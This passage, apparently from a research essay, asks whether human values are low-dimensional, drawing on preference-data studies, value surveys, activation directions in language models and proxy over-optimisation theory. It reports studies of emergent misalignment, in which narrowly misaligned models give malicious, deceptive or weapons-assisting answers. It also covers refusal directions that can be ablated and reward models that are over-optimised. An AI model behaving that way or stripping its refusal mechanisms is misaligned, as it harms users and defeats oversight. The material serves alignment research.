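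But the planted preferences were much easier to find than real ones are likely to be. On the artificial people, the method already reached 89% at rank 1, where people can differ only in whether they like or dislike a single direction. Most of the planted disagreement must therefore have been along one axis, despite the ten qualities. The artificial people also never made mistakes, and the test left out pairs where they had almost no preference.

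The signal planted in PRISM was also very large. At the weaker of the two strengths that Eldagla and colleagues report, it was half the typical distance between two replies. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two replies typically differ along a random direction by only 1/64 of the distance between them, so the signal was about 32 times as large as a typical difference along one direction. They accept that their controls do not rule out weaker preferences or preferences that take another form.

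### What the missing differences could mean

Perhaps people want much the same things from a chatbot. Most requests are for information or help with a task, and almost everyone prefers a correct and clear answer. But people seem to choose differently when the replies force a choice between values. Zhang and colleagues showed 15,000 people in the same five countries replies selected to lean towards traditional or secular values, or towards security or self-expression. In every country, many people fell on each side of both axes.

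Chance accounts for some of that spread, so people differ less than their plotted scores do. Each person saw 20 of the 60 prompts, and about 70% of the prompts concerned these two axes, so each person made roughly seven choices per axis. Zhang and colleagues scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged the scores. If everyone picked at random among the three replies, the averages would still have a standard deviation of about 0.15.

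The replies in PRISM may also have been too similar for people to disagree about. When Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four replies from one model to everyday prompts, only about 15% of the sets included a reply with traditional values. They then relabelled PRISM with a judge model that always chose the reply closer to a given value. Language models fine-tuned on these labels hardly moved towards that value. When the replies instead came from a prompt asking for four responses with diverse values, the tuned models beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time. A person's ratings in PRISM could therefore show almost no sign of their values, even if those values were strong and consistent. This explanation works less well for Community Alignment, which used such diverse replies in the opening turn of each conversation and still gave a null result.

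Raters' own inconsistency can hide differences too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists 44 cases in PRISM where the same person scored identical replies to an identical prompt 15 to 90 points apart, on a scale of about 100. The search included only gaps of at least 15 points, so the cases show that large inconsistencies happen but not how often.

Accuracy is not very sensitive to such differences. Suppose the score gap between two replies has a shared part with a standard deviation of 1 and an independent personal part with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both are normally distributed, a model that captures only the shared part predicts about 67% of choices, and one that captures both parts perfectly predicts about 69%. Modelling personal tastes half as strong as the shared ones would therefore add only two percentage points. That is still ten times the margin reported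 for Community Alignment. If people differed that much along a few common axes, and the embedding carried those axes, 225 pairs per person should have been enough to recover at least part of the gain.

The embedding might not carry the distinctions on which people disagree. It came from a reward model trained on pooled preferences, and such training does little to preserve these distinctions because people's opposite choices cancel out. Neither planted test can detect this problem, since both used preferences defined by directions in the embedding itself.

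People may also differ in ways that few others share, which matters more for counting dimensions because a low-rank model can find differences only if many people differ along the same axes. Suppose one person can't stand exclamation marks, another wants every recipe in grams and a third distrusts any answer that mentions a brand. Each departs from the average in a direction that hardly anyone else shares. Twenty shared directions could not describe 200 such people, and 225 comparisons can't locate one person's direction among 4,096 dimensions without a strong hint about where to look. The null result is therefore compatible with people differing along almost no dimensions or along a very large number.

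### Studies that report six or ten

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) also write each person's reward as a weighted sum of shared rewards, and on PRISM they found diminishing returns beyond six. However, most of the labels came from language models. The method needs different people to judge the same replies, which doesn't happen in PRISM, so the researchers had language models play the participants and produce 50 judgements per prompt. The figure of six may therefore reflect how a language model varies its role-play. It also depends on the limit of 40 answers per simulated person, since the method could fit more weights with more answers.

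In a small test with 28 volunteers, the system rewrote GPT-4o's answers to suit each volunteer after 15 choices. Volunteers preferred the rewritten version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Each comparison was with GPT-4o's default answer, not with an answer rewritten for another volunteer, so a single style that most volunteers liked could have won just as often.

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) fixed the number of dimensions at ten in advance. They asked a language model to give reasons for each option in a set of choices and to condense the reasons into named dimensions, such as public versus private for moral dilemmas. Then they found the direction in an embedding that matched each name. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, models of individual preferences predicted new choices better with these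 directions than with random ones.

The ten directions captured about 14% to 17% of the variance between options in those two domains, roughly half of what the top ten principal components could capture. Fifteen directions captured a similar share for wines, but only 6% for free-form chatbot replies. As in the loan example, a direction can matter to people's choices even if the options vary more along other directions. Ten is also a convenient number when each person makes only a few choices, and more directions might be useful in a larger experiment.

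### Values on a circle

Psychologists and political scientists have counted axes of disagreement for much longer, and they usually find one or two. In *Universals in the Content and Structure of Values* (1992), Shalom Schwartz asked people in 20 countries, mostly schoolteachers and university students, to rate 56 values as guiding principles in their lives. The values included wealth, obedience, an exciting life and social justice, and the scale ran from −1 (opposed to the person's values) to 7 (of supreme importance).

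Schwartz calculated how strongly the ratings of each pair of values correlated across people, then placed the values on a flat map with highly correlated ones close together. They formed a rough circle of ten types. Benevolence lies beside universalism and opposite achievement and power, while self-direction and stimulation lie opposite security, conformity and tradition. Two axes summarise the circle, one contrasting self-enhancement with concern for others and the other contrasting openness to change with conservation. Similar maps appeared in most of the samples, which is strong evidence that the oppositions aren't peculiar to one culture.

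The map doesn't show that two numbers are enough to describe a person's values, because Schwartz's mapping technique uses only the order of the correlations. If every positive correlation were half as large, the order and the map would stay the same, but a person's position on the map would reveal much less about their ratings. For the same reason, the technique doesn't give a share of variance explained. A short list of broad words also can't reveal disagreements about specific situations, such as whether to lie to a friend who wants to borrow £500.

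### Countries and the people in them

The World Values Survey asks representative samples, usually of at least 1,000 people per country, about religion, family, politics and much else. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel applied factor analysis, a relative of PCA, to ten of its questions and found two axes. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values and is based on questions about God, abortion, national pride and respect for authority. The second runs from survival to self-expression values and is based on questions about trust, happiness, tolerance of homosexuality and willingness to sign a petition. Together they explain about 70% of the variation between countries in the answers.

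That figure describes country averages, and averaging removes most of what makes individuals differ. Suppose the answers to ten questions depend on one national axis, which accounts for 10% of the variance in each answer, while the other 90% is personal and uncorrelated across questions. PCA on individuals then gives a leading component with 19% of the variance. If the same people's answers are averaged over 1,000 people per country, the personal variance shrinks by a factor of 1,000 and the leading component explains 99%.

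Something like this happens in the real survey, where answers to the ten questions correlate much more weakly among individuals than among countries. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods, in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey* (2016), found that the two sets of attitudes are coherent among individuals only in a few rich, postindustrial countries. Welzel and Inglehart replied that a national average can be meaningful even if its components don't correlate among individuals. This is a fair defence of using the map to describe countries, but it doesn't show that two numbers can capture one person's values.

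### Legislators and voters

Votes in a legislature offer a better test than surveys in one respect, because each member makes hundreds of recorded choices. An ideal-point model gives legislator *i* a position *x*ᵢ on a line and gives each vote *j* two positions, *y*ⱼ for what happens if the motion passes and *n*ⱼ for what happens if it fails. Legislators tend to choose the nearer one. If they care about squared distance, the advantage of voting yes is

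$$(x_i-n_j)^2-(x_i-y_j)^2=2(y_j-n_j)\,x_i+(n_j^2-y_j^2)$$

For each vote, the model adds a constant to a multiple of the legislator's position. A logistic function turns the sum into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal applied a model of this type, with a different formula for the effect of distance, to nearly two centuries of recorded votes in the US Congress. In *Congress* (1997) they report that one dimension, roughly left to right, correctly classifies about 83% of individual votes. A second dimension, which mattered most when race and civil rights divided the parties internally, raises this to about 85%. If the winning side typically has two thirds of the members, always guessing that a member votes with the winners would be wrong about 33% of the time. The first dimension would then remove about half of these errors, and the second would remove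 only a few more.

Legislators, however, face pressure to vote with their party, and party leaders decide which questions come to a vote. A single axis may therefore reflect how parties organise conflict more than how members think. Ordinary citizens' opinions look much less one-dimensional. Benjamin Lauderdale, Chris Hanretty and Nick Vivyan, in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (2018), used surveys that asked the same Americans the same policy questions more than once. A single ideological axis accounted for about one seventh of the variation in answers. Stable opinions particular to each person accounted for about three sevenths, and inconsistency over time for the rest. Adding a second axis raised ideology's share to about two sevenths.

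On these political questions, stable personal views that don't fit a common axis account for more of the disagreement than ideology does. If preferences about chatbot replies are similar, a low-rank reward model would miss most of the stable differences between people, and instability in people's answers would make the rest harder to detect.

### What nobody disagrees about

All of these methods start by setting aside what people share. A correlation between two values depends on how each person's ratings differ from the average, so the average drops out. PCA on people's answers subtracts the average answer to each question. The ideal-point model keeps the shared part as a separate constant for each vote, *n*ⱼ² − *y*ⱼ², but doesn't count these constants as dimensions. A one-dimensional model of 1,000 votes therefore contains 1,000 numbers for how popular each motion was at the centre of the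 scale. Poole and Rosenthal also left out votes on which fewer than 2.5% of members were in the minority, since near-unanimous votes provide almost no information about where members differ.

People can share much of their ordering of values. In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared the average importance of the ten types of value in dozens of countries. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism consistently ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation ranked lowest. In 83% of the samples, the ranking had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the worldwide ranking. Schwartz's circle describes how individuals differ from this common order.

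PRISM's opening survey has the same pattern on a smaller scale. Participants rated how important it is that a language model be factual, fluent or helpful, and the average scores were between 86 and 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of about 15. Their ratings of how important it is that a model reflect their own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. The values question has about three times the variance of the factuality question, so PCA would give it more weight even though participants rated factuality as more important.

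People's values could therefore differ along only a few axes even if, as Yudkowsky claims, human values contain many independent facts. For example, hardly anyone would think to dispute that a good experience requires somebody conscious to enjoy it, so this requirement would probably not appear on any map of disagreement.

Suppose the embedding in the loan example has a third entry that records how safe a reply is, and both raters give it a weight of 10. Their weights are now (2, 1, 10) and (1, 2, 10), and PCA on these weights finds exactly one axis, (1, −1, 0), which trades honesty against warmth. This axis captures the whole difference between the two raters, but it leaves out safety because they weight it equally. A model that kept only this axis would give the same score to a safe recipe for cleaning a bathroom and one that fills the room with chlorine gas, as long as both were equally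 honest and equally warm.

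## Value directions in the internal activity of language models

PCA on the two raters' weights left out safety because both raters cared about it equally. A language model may represent safety internally whether or not people disagree about it, and researchers have looked for such representations in models' activity. They often find a single direction that changes how the model behaves. This is weak evidence that values are low-dimensional, because one direction can control a behaviour without containing the model's information about it.

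### Finding a direction and testing it

As a language model processes text, each layer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called its activation. A simple way to find a direction for a value is to average the activations of texts that express it, average those of texts that don't, and subtract the second average from the first. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, did this for ten values from Schwartz's theory. They gave models 26,334 queries from real conversations and used GPT-4o-mini to sort the replies by whether they expressed a given value, such as benevolence. The difference between the two groups' average activations was the benevolence vector.

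Suppose each activation had only two entries, and the average was (4, 3) for the benevolent replies and (1, −1) for the others. The difference is (3, 4), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to a length of 1.

An alternative is a linear probe, a small classifier that learns a weight for each entry to tell the two groups apart. Its weights also form a direction, which can differ from the difference of means. If the first entry varies a lot within both groups for unrelated reasons, a probe tends to give it less weight, but the difference of means does not account for that variation.

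A direction can separate two groups of texts without affecting what the model writes, so researchers also intervene. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is writing. Ablation removes whatever lies along the direction. For an activation *x* and a direction *v* of length 1, it gives

$$x'=x-(x\cdot v)\,v$$

The activation (5, 5) extends 5×0.6 + 5×0.8 = 7 units along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Ablating the direction removes those 7 units and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to it. A direction is sufficient for a behaviour if steering along it produces the behaviour, and necessary if ablating it stops the behaviour.

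A vector can also represent more than its label suggests. Han and colleagues extracted another vector for each value from replies to prompts that told the model to prioritise that value. It overlapped with the original vector, and both could steer the model. But the part found only in the prompted vectors made the model follow instructions more closely in general, even in translation tasks. A vector labelled "benevolence" may therefore partly represent following instructions.

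### How many directions refusal takes

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction governs whether a chat model refuses a request. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several directions that affect refusal independently, though those found later had weaker effects. It also describes refusal using cones, each containing all combinations of a few directions with non-negative weights. A cone therefore contains infinitely many directions, but a few are enough to define it.

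*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. If every pair had a cosine of 0.5, the strongest common direction would account for 55% of the vectors' total squared length, and ten others would account for about 4.5% each. It would therefore take nine directions to account for 90%.

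### Narrow bad training and broad misalignment

Striking evidence for a general direction of badness comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave on one narrow task makes it misbehave elsewhere. Betley and colleagues discovered this by training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence to someone who wanted to make money quickly.

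Two studies from 2025 suggested that a very small change inside a model can be enough to make it misaligned. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) summarise both in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Turner and colleagues tested updates as small as a rank-1 change to a single weight matrix, and found that models with as few as 14 billion weights could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time. Soligo and colleagues took a misaligned model's average activation on bad replies and subtracted its average activation on good ones. Adding the resulting vector to an ordinary model made it misaligned, and removing the vector from several differently trained misaligned models made them better behaved. They also found separate vectors for particular kinds of misalignment.

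Wang and colleagues looked for the relevant directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary. Their dictionary had 2.1 million directions. They selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after bad training, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others respond to sarcasm.

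These ten directions have different effects. Steering with the toxic persona direction made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with a direction for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. The misaligned models also differed in how they misbehaved, and no single direction reproduced any model's pattern. One direction can therefore make a model broadly worse without accounting for all the ways models misbehave.

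The direction also depends on the training data. Soligo and colleagues had found that models trained on different bad datasets had very similar misalignment vectors, with cosines mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, repeated the comparison with a wider range of data:

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
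| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

Rewriting the medical advice as code kept its content but reduced the cosine to 0.46, so the vector partly reflects the format of the data. Li and colleagues also removed these vectors from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which originally gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own vector reduced that to 1.3%, but removing the vector from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. Removing a random vector would be a useful comparison, since removing any direction might disturb a model. Still, if both vectors captured a universal direction for misalignment, removing either one should have reduced the rate.

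*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It found only limited evidence of stable internal signatures of misalignment. It also found that misaligned models' apparent recovery after a handful of good examples depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data.

### One direction for "elephant"

In the forum discussion of *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, one commenter took emergent misalignment as evidence that a very small subspace underlies a model's understanding of morality. Another objected that a model probably also has one direction, or very few, for "elephant". Yet nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number, because the number is useful only to a system that already knows about elephants.

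The objection depends on the difference between the number of directions and description length, which is the amount of information needed to specify something from scratch. Almost all of the knowledge is already in the pretrained weights, which is why a direction for "good" can be short and why training only 13 numbers could improve a model's mathematics.

Wang and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning fit this explanation. Their models received only a score for each answer, which carries far less information than a full example of bad advice. The models still became broadly misaligned. The researchers suggest that misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

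The commenter who had cited emergent misalignment accepted much of the objection but pointed out that the description can't be arbitrarily long. A model with 8 billion weights fits into 8 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, and that includes everything else the model has learned. This limit is loose, since 8 gigabytes can hold the text of thousands of novels.

The commenter also suggested that a general goodness direction might be only the first principal component, with later ones capturing subtler and sometimes opposing ideas of goodness, and guessed that fewer than ten components would explain most of the variance. Researchers can test this claim, unlike the argument about elephants, by looking at the later components.

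### What the later components contain

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested behaviour instead of activations. They trained eight models on each of 13 bad datasets and measured how far each of the 104 resulting models had moved towards eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. The first principal component explained 77.5% of the variance, and all eight kinds of misbehaviour increased along it. The second explained 9.8% and consisted mostly of deception. The third explained 4.1% and consisted mainly of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

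They summarise the spectrum with the participation ratio. If component *i* explains a share *p*ᵢ of the variance, this is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if one component explains everything and 8 if eight components explain equal shares. Here it was 1.63, compared with 7.38 after the researchers shuffled the behaviour labels. Like explained stress, this measure gives little weight to small components, so deception barely affects the ratio even though one component represents almost nothing else.

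These results fit the commenter's picture of a general component followed by more specific ones, but the general component is large partly because some models changed more easily than others. Bad training had a large effect on Ministral-3-14B and almost none on Qwen3.8-27B. Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average before running PCA but not each model's, so a model that changes easily scores high on every behaviour, and the first component partly measures how well the training worked.

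Models with similar overall scores can also behave differently. Among 1,317 pairs of trained models with identical scores on the standard eight-question test for emergent misalignment, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible change.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which represent character traits as directions in a model's activations. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their method needs only a written description of a trait. It generates replies that show the trait and replies that don't, then takes the difference between the average activations of the two sets. Developers can use the resulting vector to monitor or suppress the trait. Another group made ten such vectors, one for each end of each "Big Five" personality dimension, and found that they could combine them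 by simple arithmetic.

Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to explain emergent misalignment as a broad shift in character. Li and colleagues dispute this. Their misaligned models gave less evil answers to questions further from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. Models that were only told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern.

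Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped a much larger set of characters. They had three models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five prompts per role. They averaged the activations for each role and applied PCA to the averages. Between 4 and 19 components were needed to explain 70% of the variance, depending on the model.

The first component runs from fantastical characters to roles like reviewer and consultant, and the models' default assistant lies at the consultant end. Steering the models away from that end made them more likely to take on other identities. The 275 roles line up along this component in much the same way across models, with correlations above 0.92. Later components were less similar. For example, Gemma's third component was almost unrelated to Qwen's or Llama's.

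A threshold of 70% is fairly low. The roles were the same for every model, so the range from 4 to 19 shows how much the count depends on the model. PCA also drops whatever the roles share, such as any disapproval of cruelty common to the pirate and the consultant. The map describes how characters differ, and only some of those differences concern values.

### Maps of many named values

Other researchers start with a list of values and find a direction for each. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six moral concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs of sentences, and each pair had a moral and a neutral sentence matched for length, structure and topic. The average cosine between the six directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 between directions built in the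 same way for a set of non-moral concepts. So the model's representations of moral concerns appear to have something in common, though they remain mostly distinct.

The paper also reports that the six directions span five dimensions in every layer, but this gives almost no information, because subtracting the average of six vectors from each of them always leaves at most five dimensions. Six random directions would also reach that maximum, as the paper partly acknowledges. The cosines are more useful. If every pair had a cosine of 0.26, one common direction would account for 38% of the total squared length and each of the other five for about 12%.

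*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds distinct directions for different moral concerns and concludes that models do not place them all on a single scale of harm.

Even a full list of values might miss some of the directions that matter. Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas, such as one between care and authority in which a nurse breaks protocol to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. The directions for the two values in a dilemma generally accounted for only a minority of the dilemma's own direction. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the rest as a representation of the conflict itself. Some of it is probably noise, because there were only 20 examples per type of dilemma, but trade-offs between values may well need their own directions.

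In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained probes for 55 kinds of harm, from employment scams to racial hatred, and found that in all but one layer a single direction explained 95% of the variation in the probes' weights. If all 55 weight vectors had the same length and every pair had the same cosine similarity, that similarity would have to be about 0.95 to produce this result.

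The choice of comparison texts may explain much of the gap between 0.95 and 0.26. Shah and colleagues compared ten harmful prompts per category with ten harmless prompts from a general collection of instructions. Any difference in wording or subject between the two sources would therefore affect all 55 probes. The probes were 90% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources but only 65% on other data, which suggests that they partly learned to distinguish the sources. Reblitz-Richardson used matched sentences, which makes this problem less likely.

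### Steering a value without representing it

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that steering and representing are different. They extracted vectors for 20 values from about 26,000 examples and checked whether the vectors formed Schwartz's circle. Some of their methods average activations over many examples, while others adjust a vector directly until the model's output changes as desired.

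On the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the best averaging method had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the predicted circle. The three methods that target the output scored between 0.03 and 0.12, below the 0.22 for the model's raw activations. Yet both kinds steered the model about equally well.

The loan example shows how this can happen. With weights of (2, 1), the warm reply with the invented car repair scores 6. Adding (1, 0) makes it more honest and adding (0, 2) makes it warmer, and either change raises the score to 8. Any direction less than 90 degrees from (2, 1) raises the score, so the score alone cannot identify the direction that means honesty. A real activation space has thousands of dimensions, with many more directions that could be mistaken for it.

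The linear correlation was also 0.51, so the circle, which takes exactly two dimensions, accounts for about 26% of the variation in how similar the 20 vectors are to one another. The rest could be noise or further dimensions of value that the theory leaves out.

Shah and colleagues removed the direction that a probe had found for a kind of harm, then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe could still recognise that harm accurately. Removing all 55 such directions while the model was writing barely changed its behaviour, raising the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 89% to 91%. But steering along the single strongest direction almost eliminated unsafe replies. That direction was enough to change the behaviour, but the model also had information about harm outside it, and even outside all 55.

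Finding a sufficient direction therefore puts no upper limit on how many directions a model needs to represent values. A model needs 20 directions to represent 20 values that can vary independently, even if a single direction can increase all of them.

### Four components of preference training

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* also relies on an experiment on preference training. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B on 80 pairs of responses labelled by people. Chaudhury used activation patching, which runs both models on the same text and copies one layer's activations from the tuned model into the base model. Chaudhury then measured the log probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one.

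Copying a full layer gave an average effect of 160.3. Chaudhury then used singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA, to keep only the four strongest components of the tuned activations, and copying these gave 161.6. Chaudhury reports that the four components hold about 15% of the variance and concludes that alignment is low-rank.

This conclusion has several problems. A table in the paper lists an unexplained "variance ratio" of 0.986 for the same four components. If this means they hold 98.6% of the variance, copying them copies nearly the whole layer, and the result is unsurprising. The decomposition, as described, also does not subtract the average activation first, so the strongest component may mostly reflect what all texts have in common. Finally, the paper describes the tuned model as trained on preferences in some places and by supervised fine-tuning in another,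 so it is unclear how much of the difference between the models, if any, comes from preferences.

The evidence for a single important layer is also odd. A regression picked out layer 8, but with a negative coefficient, so a larger difference between the two models at that layer went with a smaller gain. The four-component test used layer 9 instead.

The effect could also come from damage to the base model combined with a difference in response length. A value of 160 is far too large to be an average per token, so it must be a sum over whole responses, which depends on their length. If copying activations damages the model enough to lower the log probability of every token by 2, and the rejected responses are 80 tokens longer on average, the measured effect would be 160 even if the model had learned nothing about preferences.

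Chaudhury ran controls with random activations, but copying in the four strongest components of the base model's activations would be a more direct check. These activations contain nothing from preference training, so an effect near 160 would mean that the preferences are not in the four components.

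## When ignored directions start to matter

PCA, stable rank and the participation ratio all give little weight to directions in which the data hardly vary. This does little harm while new cases resemble the old ones, but a system that acts on a model of human values can make new cases differ from the old ones.

Suppose that the value of an outcome is *a* + *b*, and that the two attributes vary independently. In the data, *a* has a standard deviation of 10 and *b* has a standard deviation of 1, so *b* accounts for about 1% of the variance in value. A model that keeps only *a* still picks the better of two outcomes about 97% of the time. But suppose an optimiser uses this model as its score and raises *a* by 100, and each unit of *a* gained lowers *b* by 1.5 units. The score rises by 100, but *b* falls by 150, so the value falls by 50.

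A unit of *b* always counted as much as a unit of *a*. Its share of the variance was small only because it had not yet moved far from its average. After the optimisation, *b* is 150 standard deviations below that average, far outside the range of the data.

The same optimiser would be harmless if it could only choose among outcomes like those in the data. Among 1,000 such outcomes, the highest *a* would typically be about 32 above average. The *b* of that outcome would, on average, be no different from the rest, so the value would also rise by about 32. The damage comes from a trade-off between *a* and *b* that is absent from the data.

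### The same model, a different question

Gutenkunst and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty of a prediction *y* from a fitted model. Written in terms of the eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors *v* of the Fisher matrix, it is approximately

$$\sigma_y^2=\sum_k\frac{(g\cdot v_k)^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where *g* lists how much *y* changes with each parameter. A sloppy direction has a small λ, so it adds a lot of uncertainty unless *g* has almost no component along it. The data determine λ, but the question determines *g*.

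Suppose a developer doesn't know the weights on *a* and *b*, both of which are actually 1, and collects ratings of 100 outcomes, each with a noise of 10. The Fisher matrix then has eigenvalues of about 100 for the weight on *a* and 1 for the weight on *b*. The ratings therefore determine the weight on *a* to within 0.1 and the weight on *b* to within 1.

| Change to predict | True change in value | Uncertainty |
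|---|---|---|
| *a* up by 10, *b* up by 1 | 11 | 1.4 |
| *a* up by 100, *b* down by 150 | −50 | 150 |

The first change is typical of the data, and the model predicts it well. The developer couldn't even tell whether the second change was good or bad.

*An information-matching approach to optimal experimental design and active learning* (Kurniawan, Neilsen and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a way of choosing data. The method calculates one Fisher matrix for the training data and another for the desired predictions at the desired precision. The training data are sufficient if the first matrix minus the second has no negative eigenvalues. To predict the optimiser's change to within 25, the developer would need about 3,600 ratings of ordinary outcomes, but only 52 if *b* varied as much as *a* in the rated outcomes.

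The savings can also be large in practice. For a 15-parameter model of the forces in molybdenum disulfide, seven of 2,000 candidate arrangements of atoms were enough to predict how the material's energy changes under strain to the target precision of 10%. But the method works only if someone knows in advance what the model must predict, which is harder when an optimiser is searching for options nobody has considered.

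### Optimising an incomplete list of attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that leaving out even one attribute eventually does unlimited harm under certain conditions. Their world has *L* attributes, and an optimiser maximises a proxy that includes only some of them. The theorem assumes that:

1. Value is continuous and rises with every attribute.
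2. One constraint, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, determines which states *s* are possible, and *C* is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. The attributes therefore compete for shared resources.
3. For any level *u*, the possible states worth at least *u* form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.
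4. The proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute it includes, and the optimiser pushes it as high as it can go.
5. Some omitted attribute can fall far enough before it hits its minimum.

Under these conditions, value eventually drops below any level *u*, provided the minimum in the last condition is low enough for that *u*.

The proof starts with the set of possible states worth at least *u*. This set is compact, so one of its states has the highest proxy score. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly from that state leaves the proxy score unchanged and creates slack in the constraint, which can be used to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The new state has a higher proxy score than every state worth at least *u*, so it must be worth less than *u*. A thorough optimiser will eventually exceed the first state's score, and from then on the value is below *u*.

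A small example meets the conditions. Let the value be −*e*<sup>−*a*</sup> − *e*<sup>−*b*</sup>, so that each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before, and let *a* + *b* be at most 0. An optimiser that maximises *a* passes through these states:

| *a* | *b* | Value |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.1 |
| 3 | −3 | −20.1 |

The optimisation helps at first because *a* is scarce. Someone who checked only the second row would conclude that the proxy worked.

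The earlier example, with its fixed trade-off rate of 1.5, violates the compactness condition. An optimiser that maximised *b* instead would gain 1.5 units of *b* for each unit of *a* it gave up, so value would keep rising. Whether an incomplete proxy does harm in this example depends on which attribute it leaves out.

If the attributes don't share resources, the second assumption fails. Suppose *a* and *b* each have their own limit of 10. The constraint is then no longer strictly increasing in every attribute. Lowering *b* frees no resources for raising *a*, so the swap in the proof is impossible. The optimiser can reach the highest possible *a* without changing *b*. Harm is no longer guaranteed, but it can still happen because the proxy doesn't penalise lowering *b*.

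The size of the loss depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content. Its value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. If none of them can go below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Maximising only the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. The floor at zero therefore limits the loss to about 30%.

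The theorem therefore supports Yudkowsky's view that a small omission can destroy most of the value, but only where its assumptions hold. The meta-review from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) raised a similar concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings. Chatbot replies share some resources, such as length and the reader's attention, but it is much less clear that honesty and accuracy compete for any resource.

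Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work in their model. One is to forbid the optimiser from changing any omitted attribute. The other is to keep updating the proxy so it always contains the attributes that currently yield the most value per unit of resources. The second works only when the steps are small and the optimiser wastes nothing. Both are difficult to apply to a reward model simplified with PCA, because PCA has removed the attributes that need protection.

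Even a complete list may not be enough if the weights are slightly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy assigns a small reward to a state that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. The reward for reaching the goal is far larger, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Its average proxy reward is higher if it stays in the intermediate state forever, so it never reaches the goal.

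### Over-optimised reward models

Experiments on language models show the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters to avoid the cost of human labels. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

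They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of replies has moved from that of the original model. One way to optimise is best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with log *d* in place of the second *d*.

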